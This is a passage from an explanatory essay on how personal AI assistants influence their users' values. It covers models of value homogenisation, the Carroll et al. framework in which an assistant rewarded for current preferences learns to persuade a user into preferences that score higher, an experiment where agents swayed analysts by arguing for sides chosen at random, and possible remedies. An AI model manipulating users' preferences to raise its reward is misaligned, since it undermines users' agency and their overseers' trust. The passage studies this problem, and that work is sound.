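If the two weights are equal, $V$ is 1/3, so the pair settle at +1/3 and −1/3, values that suit neither of them very well. Tomašev and colleagues call this *normative mode collapse* and show that as social influence becomes overwhelming, a whole population's values collapse to the average of everyone's best values.

The AI's pull doesn't appear in the equation. When conditions are static, each assistant's estimate of its user eventually becomes accurate, and after that the assistant no longer shifts her views. The assistants can affect how quickly the pair reach +1/3 and −1/3, but the pair would have ended up there without them. This result is therefore not evidence that personal AI homogenises its users.

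Assistants can make people more alike if they all pull in the same direction. Tomašev and colleagues report that when developers give every assistant the same values in another version of the model, subcultures move closer together even if social influence is weak. If assistants in the two-person example added a pull towards 0 as strong as each of the other two influences, the pair would settle at +1/4 and −1/4. Even if the two people had never met, the assistants would bring them to +1/2 and −1/2.

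The strength of this pull in practice is an empirical question, but the experiment with the analysts shows that an agent's arbitrary preference can move experts. Tomašev and colleagues also cite Jakesch and colleagues, who found that writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy, and Costello and colleagues, who found that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, for at least two months. The latter result also shows that AI influence can leave people better off, and that making them more alike isn't always bad, since little of value is lost when fewer people believe the moon landing was faked.

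### What the model takes for granted

In the model, a person does better the closer her values are to $E$, so the AI's pull harms her by keeping her away from $E$. But at a firm where everyone works late and the managers promote people who do, the values that serve Lena best may be those of her colleagues. In that case, an assistant that reminded her how much she used to enjoy her evenings would make her worse adapted. People who think the assistant should discount what she learned from her colleagues would say the reminder helps her. We can't use the model to settle this disagreement, because choosing $E$ already assumes an answer.

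The problem is more serious when a society's norms are bad. Huckleberry Finn fit poorly into his society when he helped Jim. In the model, an assistant that taught him to feel better about turning Jim in would have raised his score. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no prescriptive ethical claims and that resisting some social processes can be morally necessary. So a reader can accept their mathematics about delay without agreeing that the delay is a loss.

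The model also assumes that advice is less useful than it could be. Its assistants have information about what their users value but not about how conditions are changing, so they can only pull people towards the past. A good assistant would tell Lena that firms in her field had started to promote people who go home at five. If this information raised her learning weight from 0.05 to 0.1, then even with $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ both at 0.1 she would be 20 steps behind, the same as with no assistant. The paper's proof that more AI influence always means more error applies only to assistants that don't provide such help. None of the weights comes from measurements of real people, so the model shows the direction of each weight's effect but not how large it will be.

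### Rewarding an AI for preferences it can change

An AI may also have an incentive to change people's preferences, as Russell worried. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual reinforcement learning framework, which has a single fixed reward function, to include this possibility. In the extended framework, called a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, a person's reward function can change over time, partly because of the AI's actions. Once a person has several reward functions, the designers have to decide which one the AI should satisfy.

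The table uses invented scores out of ten to show the difficulty. The assistant can present both job offers fairly, in which case Lena takes the one with shorter hours, or spend a month talking her into loving long hours, in which case she takes the other.

| | Lena's preferences now | Lena's preferences after a month of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Both offers presented fairly, shorter-hours job | 7 | 4 |
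| A month of persuasion, long-hours job | 3 | 9 |

If the designers reward the assistant for satisfying whatever preferences Lena has at the time, persuasion scores 9 and fairness scores 7. Training by trial and error favours whatever scores higher, so the assistant can learn to change Lena's preferences without intending to manipulate her. Carroll and colleagues argue that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward this kind of influence even if nobody meant them to.

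Scoring everything by the preferences Lena has now would prevent it, since persuasion would then score 3. But this rule would stop the assistant from helping her change in ways she might welcome. If she finds opera boring now, an evening class that would teach her to love it scores badly. An even more cautious rule would require every version of Lena to be at least as satisfied as she would have been without the AI's help, so any one past or future self could block a change.

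Designers could also shorten the period over which they reward the AI. An assistant rewarded only for today's satisfaction gains nothing from a month of persuasion. But it could still gain from influence that works within the day, and it would have no reason to help with plans that take longer. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment and find that each one either risks influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be very useful. They conclude there may be no straightforward solution.

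### Governing how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran think designers should govern how AI systems influence people's preferences over time instead of looking for the right fixed preference. They see this as a problem of control, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a changing system. The AI's actions and interface design affect both the world and the person who evaluates it, so designers are responsible for both effects. In their view, people's preferences should remain coherent, rest on good evidence, and be ones people endorse on reflection. Designers should also limit manipulation, and when the AI is uncertain what people want, it should leave them with more power over their lives.

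They argue that no assistant can avoid influencing people. Even the wording of a question can affect the answer. People are more likely to favour a medical treatment if they hear how many patients survive than if they hear how many die, although the figures are equivalent. Choosing something can also make a person like it more, especially if the original preference was weak or uncertain. So if Lena's assistant keeps booking the same café and she keeps agreeing, she may come to prefer that café without anyone having argued for it.

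Kanwal and Tran also point out that societies often shape preferences deliberately, and that this is not always wrong. Schools try to teach fairness and tolerance, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. Kanwal and Tran take these examples as evidence that influence can support a person's agency. That seems right, but it makes the choice of aims more important. Parents and voters have some say in what schools teach, whereas people who use an assistant rarely have any say in what it encourages.

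The analysts' experiment is a hard case for this proposal. Many of the analysts regarded the result as their own judgement, the agents' arguments were methodologically sound, and the agents had instructions not to distort the data, so most of the influence looks acceptable. But influence in the opposite direction would have looked equally acceptable, and a coin flip determined which side the agent took. The analysts also didn't know that the agent had taken a side. A rule for governing preference change would need to consider both what the AI told the person and what else she might have heard.

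### Comparing the remedies

Designers could have the assistant update its picture of its user faster. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, this removes most of the AI's drag, as the table of delays shows. But faster updating doesn't address the influence of a model's built-in leanings, and it makes the assistant quicker to treat the effects of its own advice as Lena's settled preference. The assistant would also follow every passing enthusiasm, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that very rapid adjustment could make the system oscillate.

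Weaker influence avoids more of these problems, but it can make the assistant less useful. When Lena asks which job she should take, an assistant that refuses to answer has little influence and isn't much help. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the AI could weaken its pull when a person's values no longer fit her conditions and strengthen it again once they do. In their simulation, this works properly only if the assistant also learns faster during the change. Otherwise it keeps its old picture of her and later pulls her back towards it. To know when to weaken its pull, the assistant would also have to measure how badly her values fit her conditions, which requires the contested judgement about what $E$ is.

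Showing people the alternatives directly addresses one-sided argument. Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents present the case for both options, ask for the expert's opinion before recommending anything, and leave certain decisions clearly to humans. Lena's assistant could list what she would gain and lose at each firm and leave the ranking to her. Asking for her opinion first would protect her less than it might seem, since analysts who had stated an opinion still switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed. But she could at least see afterwards whether she had switched. The assistant would still choose which alternatives to show and how to describe them.

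A record of where each preference came from would let the assistant avoid counting its own influence as evidence about Lena. It could note that she first called herself ambitious in a message the assistant had drafted, or that she began ranking long hours first the day after it had argued for them. As the analysts' explanations show, we can't rely on people to supply this information, but the assistant has the conversations. In this section's opening example, the record would show Lena at 0.4 before any advice and at 0.6 afterwards. The assistant shouldn't automatically go back to 0.4, because the advice might have been good, but it could tell her about the change and ask whether she was glad of it.

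The record wouldn't separate the assistant's influence on Lena from her colleagues' if both were pushing her the same way in the same month. It would also be useful to anyone who wanted to influence her, since it would show which arguments had worked on her before. Lena would need to be able to read and delete it, and the company that runs the assistant would need to keep it from whoever sells the advertising.
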